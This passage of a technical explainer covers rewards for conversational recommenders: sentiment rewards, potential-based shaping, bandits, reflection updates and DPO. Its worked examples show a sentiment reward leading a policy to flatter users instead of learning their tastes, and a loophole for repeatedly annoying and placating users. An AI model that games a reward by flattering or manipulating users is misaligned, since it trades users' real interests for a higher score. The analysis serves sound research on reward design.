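Each $A$ is an *advantage*, which measures how far a result lies above or below the average of comparable attempts. The outcome advantage is the same for every turn in a dialogue. The reaction advantage compares, for example, the third reaction in one dialogue with the third in other attempts at the same task. The comparison is rough because those dialogues may have reached different stages by then. Zhao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at or below 0.5 so that the verified outcome would dominate.

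Across nine sets of simulated customer-service tasks, adding the reactions raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. Most of the gain came from the two telecom support sets. Without them, the gain was about 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger.

The timing and meaning of the reactions both mattered. In a single run with the smaller model, the gain disappeared when Zhao and colleagues shifted the reactions by one turn or randomised their signs. But the method used labels, such as confirmation or challenge, that the simulated user privately gave its own messages. A deployed system would need a judge to infer these labels from the words, and the judge would sometimes be wrong. Even with correct labels, the agent can be blamed wrongly, because it loses a point when a user changes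 their mind, whether or not it caused the change.

### Sentiment as an immediate reward

Annoyance often shows well before a dialogue fails, which makes it attractive as a turn-by-turn reward. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, tested this on a simulated telephone service for bus information. Their baseline reward was 20 for success, −10 for failure and −1 for each other turn. The sentiment versions kept the first two values and replaced the flat turn cost, where a measure of sentiment was available, with

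$$r = -5P_{\text{neg}} - P_{\text{neu}} + 10P_{\text{pos}}$$

Here the three $P$s are a detector's probabilities that the user's sentiment is negative, neutral or positive. The agent loses 5 points for a turn that certainly annoyed the user and 1 point, as in the baseline, for a turn that left the user neutral.

Shi and Yu trained the detector on 517 labelled turns from 50 real calls. It had an F1 score of 0.686 when it used voice, words and behaviour together. The simulated callers had no voice and no natural wording, so the experiment used only behavioural features such as interruptions, button presses and repetitions. The detector's F1 score with these features alone was 0.596. For each simulated turn, the program searched for a real call in which the system had asked for the same pieces of information the same number of times, and copied that caller's behaviour. It found a match for only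 36% of turns. The versions of the reward differed mainly in how they handled the unmatched turns.

| Reward for a turn before the end | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| −1 (baseline) | 92.4% |
| Sentiment, borrowed from a random call if there was no match | 93.8% |
| Sentiment if there was a match, otherwise −2.5 for a repeated question and −1 for other turns | 94.1% |
| As in the row above, with a further −1 for an interruption | 94.3% |

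All three sentiment rewards also shortened the average dialogue. Learning was also faster. After about 5,000 training dialogues, the version with the interruption penalty succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the baseline.

In one of Shi and Yu's examples, the system asks twice where the caller wants to go, and the caller replies, "You already knew that!" The repeated question receives −4.01 instead of −1, so the penalty falls on the turn that caused the complaint. Another irritated reply brings a penalty of 2.5 points, and the dialogue's total reward is 11.49. The baseline would have given it 16, only one point less than a similar dialogue that was one turn shorter.

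The improvement in success was small but statistically significant, and accurate sentiment may not have been the main cause, since reactions borrowed from random calls produced most of the gain. One possible explanation is that the sentiment rewards raised the average penalty per turn, which would by itself favour shorter dialogues. A baseline with a larger fixed penalty per turn would test this, but none of the four experiments included one. Giving annoyance more weight didn't always help. Doubling the repetition penalty to 5 made little difference, and raising it to 10 greatly lowered the success rate.

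The formula also has a loophole, because two delighted reactions earn 20 points, as much as completing the task. This hardly mattered in the experiment, because the simulated sentiment came from real callers to a bus line, and only 10 of the 517 labelled turns were positive. A film recommender that can joke and compliment users would have far more opportunity to exploit the loophole.

Later work compares emotions instead of rewarding them directly. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) sampled several replies at each turn and had a simulated user react to all of them. They scored positive emotions +1, neutral ones 0 and negative ones −1, then subtracted the average for that turn and divided by the spread of the scores. If all but one of the replies would keep an angry user angry, the one that calms them to neutral gets a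 high score. The conversation then continued from one reply chosen at random, so the number of replies to test grew only in proportion to the dialogue's length.

A separate reward measured success over the whole dialogue. The two rewards improved task success and users' sentiment overall, but had mixed effects on how accurately the system conveyed information. A flattering reply can still score higher than a plain one, so the method depends heavily on the success reward.

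Human trials provide some evidence that attention to emotion helps. *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024) compared emotion-aware and plain versions of two systems. The emotion-aware versions had higher success rates, by about 12 percentage points for the system trained by reinforcement learning and 7.5 for the other, and users' sentiment also improved. However, the versions differed in more than the reward, so the trials can't isolate the reward's effect.

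### How a cheerful policy can score higher

The film dialogue shows both the benefit and the danger. A pleased reaction adds 5 points to the earlier rewards, an annoyed one subtracts 5, and a neutral one changes nothing. The user might be annoyed by the romantic comedy, then either happily accept the second film or give up in annoyance.

| Dialogue | Return without sentiment | Return with sentiment |
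|---|---|---|
| First film rejected, second accepted | 8 | −6 + 0.9 × 15 = 7.5 |
| First film rejected, user gives up | −5.5 | −6 + 0.9 × (−10) = −15 |

The sentiment term widens the gap between the good dialogue and the bad one from 13.5 points to 22.5. It also penalises the romantic comedy immediately, before the dialogue ends. Annoyance and failure occur together in this example, so the term strengthens a useful signal.

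In a hypothetical example, two policies each take one turn to talk and one to recommend a film. Under the first, the system asks which films the user has enjoyed lately. The user answers neutrally, then accepts the recommended film 80% of the time. Under the second, the system tells the user that they clearly have wonderful taste. The user is pleased, but the system learns nothing, and the user accepts its film only 60% of the time. Under both policies, users who accept are pleased and the rest give up annoyed.

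| Policy | Accepted films | Return without sentiment | Return with sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about recent films | 80% | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Compliments the user | 60% | 2.6 | 8.5 |

Without sentiment in the reward, the question's total is −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5) = 5.3, and the compliment's is 2.6. With sentiment, the compliment gives −1 + 5 = 4 immediately, and the recommendation adds 0.9 × (0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 10) = 4.5, for a total of 8.5. The question's total is 8.0. Training would therefore favour the compliment, even though the recommendation fails 40% of the time after a compliment and 20% of the time after a question.

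The detector correctly registered that the compliment pleased the user, but the size of the bonus causes a problem. With these figures, the compliment earns the higher reward whenever a pleased reaction is worth more than about 4.2 points, and a designer couldn't easily know that threshold in advance.

### Shaping a reward without changing the best policy

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it caused problems long before anyone applied it to users' moods. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal. A recommender that gains points when a user's mood improves, but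 loses none when it worsens, could similarly collect points by repeatedly annoying and then placating the user.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

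The potential can be any function of the state, including an estimate of the user's mood. Whichever function is used, the shaped reward has the same best policies as the original. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies unless the designer knows more about the task.

The reason is that nearly everything cancels. Each state's potential enters once when the dialogue reaches that state and leaves again at the next turn. Over a dialogue that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_N$, the additions come to

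$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the changes in mood over a dialogue add up to the user's last mood minus the first. The first mood doesn't affect which policy is best, because it is set before the system acts. The best policy stays the same if every dialogue ends with the same potential, but it may change if the system can influence the final mood and the reward counts it.

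Suppose, without discounting, that one policy finds a film 80% of the time and leaves every user neutral, while another finds one 60% of the time but ends with a joke that leaves every user pleased. Their original returns are 6 and 3. If users start out neutral, with a potential of 0, and a pleased user has a potential of 5, the total change in mood adds nothing to the first policy's return and 5 to the second's. The second policy now has the higher return, 8 compared with 6.

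Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived this result for tasks that end and proposed setting the potential to zero wherever a training dialogue stops. The last step then subtracts whatever the potential has added. The same fix applies to dialogues that the training program cuts off after a fixed number of turns, as Lei and colleagues' program does after 15.

With this remedy, the compliment in the film example no longer brings extra reward. Neutral users have a potential of 0, so pleasing one on the first turn adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. The next turn subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the two cancel. The policies' returns go back to 5.3 for the question and 2.6 for the compliment.

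Suppose a designer leaves the factor $\gamma$ out of the formula and rewards the plain change in mood, but still discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rise of 5 followed one turn later by a fall of 5 gives a net reward of 0.5. The system could collect that reward repeatedly by raising and lowering the user's mood.

Potential-based shaping also limits the effect of the judge's errors. If the judge mistakes polite thanks for delight, the extra points are subtracted on the next turn, so the error may slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. This protection covers only the shaping term. If a false accept triggers the 10 points for an accepted film, those points are not subtracted later and can still change which policy is best.

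The method suits designers who treat mood as a clue to whether the dialogue is going well. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would equal the best return still achievable from each state, which would make learning easy. Mood is useful to the extent that it predicts that return. A designer who values a pleasant conversation in itself needs a different approach, because this kind of shaping, by design, gives pleasantness no weight in the final choice of policy. That designer has to decide how many failed recommendations a pleasant conversation is worth. Shi and Yu's formula makes this trade-off implicitly, since it rewards the level of sentiment at each turn and never subtracts that reward later. Zhao and colleagues state that their reaction term can change the best policy.

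### Combining sentiment with engagement and relevance

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback*, applied a mixed reward to a language model that recommends films. They started with a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, very small by current standards, and trained it to imitate the ReDial conversations. A reward model, which predicts the reward a response would earn, then guided further training. Other developers train such models on emoji reactions. Here the reward combined three signals:

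- engagement, meaning the time a user spends on a response;
- sentiment shift, the change in the user's tone from before a recommendation to after it;
- semantic relevance, the similarity between numerical representations of the user's request and the recommended item.

The training method was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which limits how far each update can move the model. It compares the probability of a response under the new model with its probability under the old one, and calls the ratio $\rho$. It then maximises the average of

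$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where $A$ is the response's advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio within the stated limits. Yang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Once a good response has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still brings no further gain in that update. This prevents sudden jumps, but many small updates can still carry a model a long way towards a badly chosen reward.

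The main measure was hit rate at 5, the percentage of cases in which the right item was among the top five suggestions. On ReDial it rose from 42.3 to 56.0, and on a second collection, OpenDialKG, from 38.6 to 53.4. Yang and colleagues also trained the model on each signal alone, with these results on ReDial:

| Signals in the reward | Hit rate at 5 | Gain in "satisfaction" |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 42.3 | 0% |
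| Relevance | 44.5 | 8.1% |
| Sentiment shift | 46.9 | 9.2% |
| Engagement | 48.2 | 10.4% |
| All three | 56.0 | 17.1% |

During the reinforcement learning, a program following behavioural rules took the place of real users, and the engagement times were simulated too. "Satisfaction" was a weighted average of the gains in engagement and sentiment, the same signals that the full reward had trained the model to increase. The 17.1% rise therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but provides no evidence that anyone would be more satisfied.

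The hit rate is better evidence, because it is measured against films in the recorded conversations. Sentiment shift alone raised the rate by 4.6 points, which suggests that it carries some information about which films to recommend. How much sentiment contributes to the full reward is unclear, because Yang and colleagues never tested engagement and relevance together without it. The comparison is also hard to extend to refusals, because ReDial contains so few disliked films.

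After training, the model's wording became more positive. That could reflect better recommendations or just an easier way to raise the sentiment score, and the reward can't be used to tell which. The clearest result for "satisfaction" comes from the model rewarded only for relevance, not for engagement or sentiment. Its satisfaction score rose by 8.1%, but the users were simulated.

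## Revising the estimate of a user's tastes after a rejection

Training on rewards is too slow to improve the next suggestion. A conversational recommender can adapt sooner if a separate, much smaller model chooses the items. That model holds an estimate of the user's tastes, which the system can revise between turns without retraining the language model that writes its sentences.

### Estimation, action and reflection

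Lei and colleagues built their recommender around revising its estimate of a user's tastes after a rejection. It loops through estimation, action and reflection stages. Their experiments used fixed templates instead of free text, so the system made no errors in interpreting answers.

In the estimation stage, the system scores items and attributes. It represents each user, item and attribute by an embedding, here a list of 64 numbers learned from past choices. Two embeddings that go well together have a large dot product. The score of item $v$ for user $u$ is

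$$\hat{y}(u, v) = u \cdot v + \sum_{p \in P} v \cdot p$$

where $P$ is the set of attributes the user has approved in this conversation. The first term reflects the user's long-term tastes and the second reflects what they want today. A history full of romantic comedies raises the first term for any romantic comedy, while a "yes" to "Animated?" raises the second for animated films. The score of an attribute has the same form. A "no" to an attribute appears in neither score. It enters the record of the dialogue, which may change the system's next question, but the ranking of films stays the same.

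Lei and colleagues trained the embeddings on pairs of items so that an item the user had chosen would score higher than one they hadn't. In some pairs, both items fitted the wishes the user had expressed so far, because a system that has narrowed its list to Mexican restaurants must rank those restaurants against each other. On music data, adding these pairs raised the probability that the right item outscored a wrong one from 52%, barely above chance, to 72%.

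In the action stage, a small neural network decides whether to ask about an attribute or recommend ten items. It takes four inputs:

- how evenly each attribute divides the remaining candidates;
- how much the user probably likes each attribute;
- how the earlier turns went;
- how many candidates remain.

Reflection begins when the user rejects all ten items. The system pairs each rejected item $v'$ with items $v$ that the user chose in the past, then adjusts the embeddings to reduce

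$$L = -\sum_{(v, v')} \ln \sigma\big(\hat{y}(u, v) - \hat{y}(u, v')\big)$$

plus a penalty that keeps the embeddings small. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For each pair, the adjustment moves the user's embedding in the direction $v - v'$, towards the old favourite and away from the rejected item. It moves furthest when the model had scored the rejected item well above the favourite. Three to five passes over the pairs are enough, which is fast enough to run during a conversation.

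This method works less well when the rejected item resembles those in the user's history. If the film user's history consists of romantic comedies and the rejected film is another, $v$ and $v'$ are nearly the same, so the embedding hardly moves. The adjustment also changes the items' embeddings, so a live service would need to work on a private copy of them to keep one person's rejection from altering other people's rankings.

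### What reflection added

Lei and colleagues tested the system on two datasets of users' past choices. LastFM covers 1,801 users and 7,432 musical artists with 33 attributes, and the system asked about one attribute at a time. Yelp covers 27,675 users and 70,311 businesses with 590 attributes sorted into 29 groups, and the system asked about a whole group, from which the user could pick several attributes.

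A simulated user had one target item and approved exactly the attributes that belonged to it. A dialogue succeeded if the target appeared in a list of ten items within 15 turns.

| System | LastFM success | LastFM turns | Yelp success | Yelp turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends every turn, learning only from rejections | 20.9% | 13.63 | 27.1% | 12.26 |
| Asks about the attribute that best divides the candidates | 29.0% | 13.61 | 91.9% | 5.77 |
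| Sun and Zhang's adviser, adapted | 32.5% | 13.43 | 92.3% | 5.33 |
| Lei and colleagues, without reflection | 39.3% | 12.67 | 97.0% | 4.72 |
| Lei and colleagues, complete | 42.9% | 12.45 | 97.1% | 4.71 |

Reflection, the step that updates the estimate of a user's tastes after a rejection, raised the success rate by 3.6 percentage points on LastFM and barely changed it on Yelp. Even on LastFM, it made no difference in the first five turns. The system that learned only from rejected items, without asking questions, had the worst results on both datasets, which suggests that rejected items reveal much less about a user's tastes than answers to questions do.

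On Yelp, some updates made the ranking worse. This tended to happen when the model had already ranked the right business just outside the top ten. A business in eleventh place probably resembles the ten above it, so an update that pushes those ten down can push it down too. Lei and colleagues found that these updates were more common among users whose choices the model already predicted well. The model predicted choices better on Yelp than on LastFM, which would explain why reflection helped only on LastFM. A system could therefore make smaller updates for users whose choices it already predicts well.

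### Adapting the user's representation

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2021) extended this design with FPAN, in *Adapting User Preference to Online Feedback in Multi-round Conversational Recommendation*. FPAN revises the user's embedding during the conversation through two gated modules, which are learned filters that control how much each piece of feedback changes the embedding. It uses both positive and negative feedback on attributes and items, so a "no" to "Animated?" can now affect the ranking. It also compares the user's reactions to items with their answers about attributes to work out which items and attributes caused a rejection.

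In *Rethinking Conversational Recommendations*, Haque and Wang (2022) compared the two methods on users who were not in the training data. With a limit of ten turns, FPAN raised the success rate from 42.8% to 50.8% on LastFM, from 32.0% to 39.7% on a book dataset and from 55.2% to 58.9% on the film dataset MovieLens. They attribute the improvement to the way FPAN revises the embedding. They also found that on LastFM, FPAN tended to respond to a rejection with more recommendations, when a question might have revealed what was wrong.

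Other designs change what the recommender takes as input or how it stores tastes. In *CESRec*, Wang, Gao and colleagues convert conversational feedback into invented entries in the user's history so that a recommender that predicts from past choices can use it. Kook, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowering Retrieval-based Conversational Recommendation with Contrasting User Preferences* that a single representation can blur likes and dislikes, so their model represents them separately.

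### Bandits and the value of uncertainty

A new user has no history, so the system has to decide how much to experiment. A contextual bandit is a program for this problem that repeatedly chooses one option, observes the reward for that option alone, and uses descriptions of the options to apply what it learned to others. *Conversational Contextual Bandit* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach by also asking the user questions.

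In the basic version, a list of features $x$ describes each item, and an unknown list $\theta$ describes how much the user values each feature. The expected reward is $x \cdot \theta$, where the actual reward $r$ is 1 for an accepted item and 0 for a rejected one. The system estimates $\theta$ by ridge regression, a form of line-fitting that keeps the estimate near zero until there is evidence to move it:

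$$\hat{\theta} = M^{-1} b, \qquad M = I + \sum x x^{\top}, \qquad b = \sum r\,x$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the sums run over the items shown so far. $M$ records what the system has tried, and $b$ records what the user liked. The system then chooses the item with the highest value of

$$x \cdot \hat{\theta} + \alpha \sqrt{x^{\top} M^{-1} x}$$

The second term is a confidence bonus, which is large for items unlike anything the user has reacted to. It leads the system to recommend some films because its estimates for them are uncertain. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the system explores.

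### One rejection in numbers

Suppose films have two features, lightness and romance. The user has accepted one light film with no romance, described by (1, 0). This gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{\theta} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The system now chooses between a romantic comedy at (0.8, 0.6) and an animated adventure at (1, 0), with $\alpha$ set to 1. The adventure has the higher expected reward, but the romantic comedy has the larger bonus because the user hasn't yet reacted to any romance. The system recommends the romantic comedy, which scores 1.22 to the adventure's 1.21, and the user rejects it.

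Since $r$ is 0, the rejection adds nothing to $b$. It changes only $M$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{\theta} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.405 \\ -0.143 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Film | Before the rejection | After the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic comedy | 0.40 + 0.82 = 1.22 | 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.87 |
| Animated adventure | 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21 | 0.40 + 0.64 = 1.04 |

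Each cell gives the expected reward plus the bonus. The system now suggests the animated adventure, as it should. But it has also lowered its estimate of how much the user likes light films, from 0.5 to 0.405. The rejected film was both light and romantic, and the rejection doesn't show which feature the user disliked, so the update lowers the estimates for both.

A follow-up question can separate the roles of lightness and romance in the rejection. Suppose the system asks, "Do you still want something light?" and treats the answer as a reaction to a purely light film. After a "yes", the estimate for (lightness, romance) becomes (0.576, −0.203), which restores some of the preference for lightness and attributes more of the rejection to romance. After a "no", the estimate becomes (0.288, −0.102), which attributes more of the rejection to lightness.

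If a user has not accepted anything yet, $b$ is zero, so any number of rejections leaves the estimated tastes at zero. Rejections change only the bonus, which leads the system to recommend different kinds of film. In this model, the system learns what such a user likes only after an acceptance or a "yes".

### Questions that speed up learning

Zhang and colleagues call the subjects of these questions key terms. A key term is a category or topic, such as "basketball", that covers many items, and its features are the average of those items' features. The system can therefore learn about hundreds of articles from one answer.

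Their algorithm, ConUCB, uses the answers to make a separate estimate $\tilde{\theta}$, then draws the estimate for items towards it by choosing the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\lambda \sum (x \cdot \theta - r)^2 + (1 - \lambda)\,\lVert \theta - \tilde{\theta} \rVert^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reactions to items count relative to answers about key terms. The algorithm asks about the key term whose answer would most reduce the expected error in its scores for the available items.

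Zhang and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best item. On artificial data and on Yelp reviews, ConUCB had less regret than both a bandit that asked no questions and one that asked about extra items instead of key terms. Early questions helped most. A schedule that put most of its questions near the start led to much less regret after 1,000 rounds than asking five questions every 50 rounds, even though it asked fewer in total. *Efficient Explorative Key-term Selection Strategies for Conversational Contextual Bandits* (2023) chose key terms differently and proved a tighter upper bound on regret, which grows as $d\sqrt{T \log T}$ instead of $d\sqrt{T}\log T$ for $d$ features and $T$ rounds.

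These experiments probably overstate how much asking questions would help with real users, because Zhang and colleagues generated the answers from the same linear model that the algorithm assumes. A simulated user's opinion of a category was always the average of their opinions of its items, plus some noise.

### What a "no" can refer to

How a system should respond to a rejected romantic comedy depends on why the user rejected it. If the user dislikes only that film, the system should drop it and keep similar ones. If they dislike the genre, it should demote all romantic comedies. If they watched one last night, it should leave its estimate unchanged and suggest the genre again next week. The bandit above records 0 in all three cases, and reflection treats every rejected item as something the user likes less than their old favourites.

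In Zhang and colleagues' third experiment, which used data from the Chinese news service Toutiao, the bandit that asked about extra articles did only slightly better than one that asked nothing. They explain that some users had skipped articles because they had already read something similar, not because they disliked the subject. The bandit tended to ask about these articles because the same users had liked others like them, and the rejections distorted its estimate of their tastes.

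Direct questions about an attribute can also produce misleading answers. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *HutCRS*, describe a shopper whose ideal phone has a large battery but a poor camera. The shopper says no when asked whether they want a poor camera, and a system that takes the answer literally may discard the phone they would have bought. *Adaptive Vague Preference Policy Learning for Multi-round Conversational Recommendation* (2023) calls this kind of mistake over-filtering and attributes it to the assumption that users have clear and stable wishes.

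A user's "yes" can also mislead a recommender. *Comparison-based Conversational Recommender System with Relative Bandit Feedback* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fan of the director Christopher Nolan who has mixed feelings about Michael Bay but loves his *Transformers* films. The fan says yes to both directors, so the system concludes that the fan likes them equally. The paper's proposed system asks which of the two the user prefers. In the most direct version of the method, a preference for Nolan enters the regression as a single observation, whose features are Nolan's minus Bay's and whose reward is 1. Comparisons show which tastes are stronger but not how strong they are, since doubling the strength of every taste would leave the answers unchanged. The system has to learn how strong they are from reactions to recommended items.

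### Asking about parts of a rejected item

The most direct way to find out what was wrong with a rejected item is to ask the user about it. *Conversational Product Search Based on Negative Feedback* (Bi, Ai and colleagues, 2019) argues that shoppers often can't describe their ideal product in advance but can say what they dislike about one in front of them. After a rejection, the paper's system asks yes-or-no questions about the product's details, such as whether the user wants a curved screen.

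The system then ranks every remaining product $i$ by

$$i \cdot \big(\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}u\big) + \sum_{\text{liked}} \log P(\text{yes} \mid i) + \sum_{\text{disliked}} \log P(\text{no} \mid i)$$

The first term measures how well the product suits the search request $q$ and the user $u$. Each other term estimates how likely a buyer of that product would be to give the same answer as the user. A "no" to curved screens therefore favours phones whose buyers tend to reject curved screens.

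The model learns likes and dislikes separately and estimates the probability of each description independently. If the probabilities had to add up to one, lowering the probability of a "short" battery life after a user rejected it could raise the probability of a "terrible" one.

Bi and colleagues simulated conversations from Amazon reviews of films, phones and health products. Each simulated shopper saw up to five products, one at a time, and the system could ask up to three questions about details after each. Feedback on these details improved mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right product's position in the ranking) by roughly 10% to 20%. Three older methods that used only the rejection of whole products gained little, with a significant improvement only for films. But those methods matched keywords, while Bi and colleagues' model used embeddings, so the comparison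 doesn't isolate the value of the questions.

For phones and health products, the "no" answers worked better alone than combined with the "yes" answers. Bi and colleagues suggest that a "no" rules products out, whereas someone who asks for a red phone case might also accept a pink one. Ruling products out was safer with their simulated shoppers than it would be in a shop. If reviewers had described a feature of the purchased product, the shopper said no to any other description of that feature. No simulated shopper rejected a detail and then bought a product that had it, as Qian and colleagues' phone buyer might.

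### Starting with what matters to the user

Qian and colleagues built HutCRS to avoid unhelpful questions by first finding out which aspects the user cares about. An aspect is a type of attribute. For a phone, the camera is an aspect and "low-performance" is one of its attributes. The system presents up to four aspects at a time until the user accepts at least one, then asks about attributes within the accepted aspects or recommends items. A phone buyer who doesn't care about the camera could pass over it and avoid a misleading question about its performance.

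When a user rejects an attribute, the system lowers the scores of items that have it but does not exclude them. It doubles the reduction if the attribute appears in the user's history, because the rejection then signals a change from past behaviour. The system represents the user's wishes as a tree, with aspects above attributes and attributes above items, and prunes the tree as the conversation proceeds.

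Qian and colleagues compared HutCRS with seven other systems. The strongest of the seven was MCMIPL, which offers several attributes at once but doesn't ask about aspects first.

| Data | HutCRS success | MCMIPL success | HutCRS turns | MCMIPL turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 52.8% | 48.2% | 11.33 | 11.87 |
| LastFM | 90.0% | 87.4% | 6.52 | 6.35 |
| Amazon books | 63.8% | 54.5% | 9.84 | 10.83 |
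| MovieLens | 90.2% | 88.2% | 4.16 | 3.61 |

HutCRS succeeded more often on all four collections, but it took longer on the two easier ones because it makes no recommendations until the user has accepted an aspect. Much of its advantage came from offering several aspects at once. When Qian and colleagues limited HutCRS to yes-or-no questions about aspects, its success rate on Amazon books fell to 54.1%, slightly below MCMIPL's. The special treatment of surprising answers added only about one percentage point on the two collections where they tested it.

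The experiment didn't include the phone buyer's problem. Qian and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that users approve every attribute of the item they want and reject all others. Their own simulated users followed the same rule, except that each had up to two acceptable items. The results therefore show that HutCRS finds items efficiently for consistent users, but not whether it handles ambiguous refusals better. HutCRS also can't return to aspects once it has moved on to attributes, so a user who changes their mind about the camera can't reopen the subject. Like Bi and colleagues' system, it can't record that a suggestion came at the wrong time.

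### Whether decision trees can do as well

Most of these recommenders choose their actions by reinforcement learning. Haque and Wang argue that this makes them hard to interpret and means they need a lot of training data, and that a method based on decision trees can perform better. A decision tree is a fixed set of questions in which each answer determines the next question.

Haque and Wang's decision trees sort pairs of users and items, so the same restaurant can appear at the end of several paths. An ordinary tree would put each restaurant in one place, even though one customer may describe it as cheap and another as having a drive-through. The system makes a recommendation once only a few candidates remain.

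After a rejection, the system revises its embedding $s$ of what the user wants:

$$s_{\text{new}} = s + \alpha_p\,\bar{v}_{\text{next}} - \alpha_n\,\bar{v}_{\text{rejected}}$$

$\bar{v}_{\text{rejected}}$ is the average embedding of the ten rejected items, and $\bar{v}_{\text{next}}$ is the average of the ten ranked just below them. Promoting the next ten guards against the bad updates Lei and colleagues found, in which an item just outside the list fell in the ranking along with the rejected ones. The protection is partial because $\alpha_n$ was ten times $\alpha_p$. The system then moves to another tree, which it chooses by how well the tree fits the user's earlier answers.

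These are the success rates within ten turns:

| System | LastFM | Books | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 71.9% | 43.8% | 69.2% |
| Decision trees, without the revision after a rejection | 70.4% | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| Best system using reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 39.7% | 59.6% |

Among the systems trained with reinforcement learning, FPAN was the strongest on LastFM and books, and UNICORN was the strongest on MovieLens. The trees beat the strongest of these systems on all three collections, but without the revision after a rejection, they would have led only on LastFM.

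The comparison favoured the trees in two ways. First, the other systems rely on an embedding of each user's history, but all the test users were new, so Haque and Wang gave those systems the average embedding of the training users. Second, they wrote their own simulated user, who approved an attribute only if it belonged both to the target item and to a random set of attributes that this user cared about. The trees were designed for this kind of variation, though real people also differ in what they notice.

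Results in this field depend heavily on how the test is designed. Lei and colleagues' system succeeded in 97.1% of dialogues in their own Yelp test but in 26.3% in Qian and colleagues' test, which used different questions and a different simulated user. Haque and Wang's results are good evidence that reinforcement learning is unnecessary for new users under their conditions, but much weaker evidence about users with a long history.

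One response is to improve how reinforcement learning handles new users. *Meta Policy Learning for Cold-Start Conversational Recommendation*, which Wang co-wrote with Chu and others in 2022, proposes a policy that adapts to each one. It also points out that the system needs to know a user's tastes to choose the right policy, but learns those tastes by following a policy. Haque and Wang cite this method but didn't test it against their trees, and Qian and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison a year later.

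## Learning from the reason a user gives

Suppose a recommender suggests a three-hour epic and the user replies, "Too long, and I have seen it." The first half is a reason to suggest shorter films. The second half rules out that title but is no reason to avoid similar ones. If the system records the reply only as a reward of −1, it loses both points, and it would record the same value if the user had objected to the lead actor. It would then need many more rejections to infer the user's reasons.

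*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) measured how much less a model learns when its feedback is reduced to a single number. Kara and Ersoy trained a small language model on 282 maths problems in three ways. One version learned only whether each attempt was right or wrong, another learned from a reference solution, and the third learned from a step-by-step critique of its own attempt. On 30 test problems, average accuracy was 19.7% with right-or-wrong verdicts, 30.6% with reference solutions and 35.8% with critiques.

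These figures probably overstate the benefit of the critiques. Each is the best result from several points in training, measured on the same 30 problems. The critic was also a much larger model that could see the correct solution, whereas someone using a film recommender rarely knows what the ideal recommendation would have been.

### Training on pairs of responses

One way to use a complaint is to write the response the user should have received, then train the model to prefer it to the original. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this training without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method from the usual goal of training on human preferences, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the model before this training.

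The derivation assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For the goal above, the best policy $\pi$ and the reward $r$ are then linked by

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from it. The term $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to the same conversation, so it cancels when the formula compares two of them. If $s(y)$ stands for the other term on the right, training can directly minimise

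$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The preferred response is $y_w$, the other is $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being the better one. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the formula gives the preferred response an 80% chance when $\beta$ is 1. Later updates on this pair are smaller because their size depends on the probability the formula still gives to the wrong order.

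DPO needs two responses, and a complaint comes with only one of them, the bad one. Something else has to supply the better response.

### Rewriting only the turn that failed

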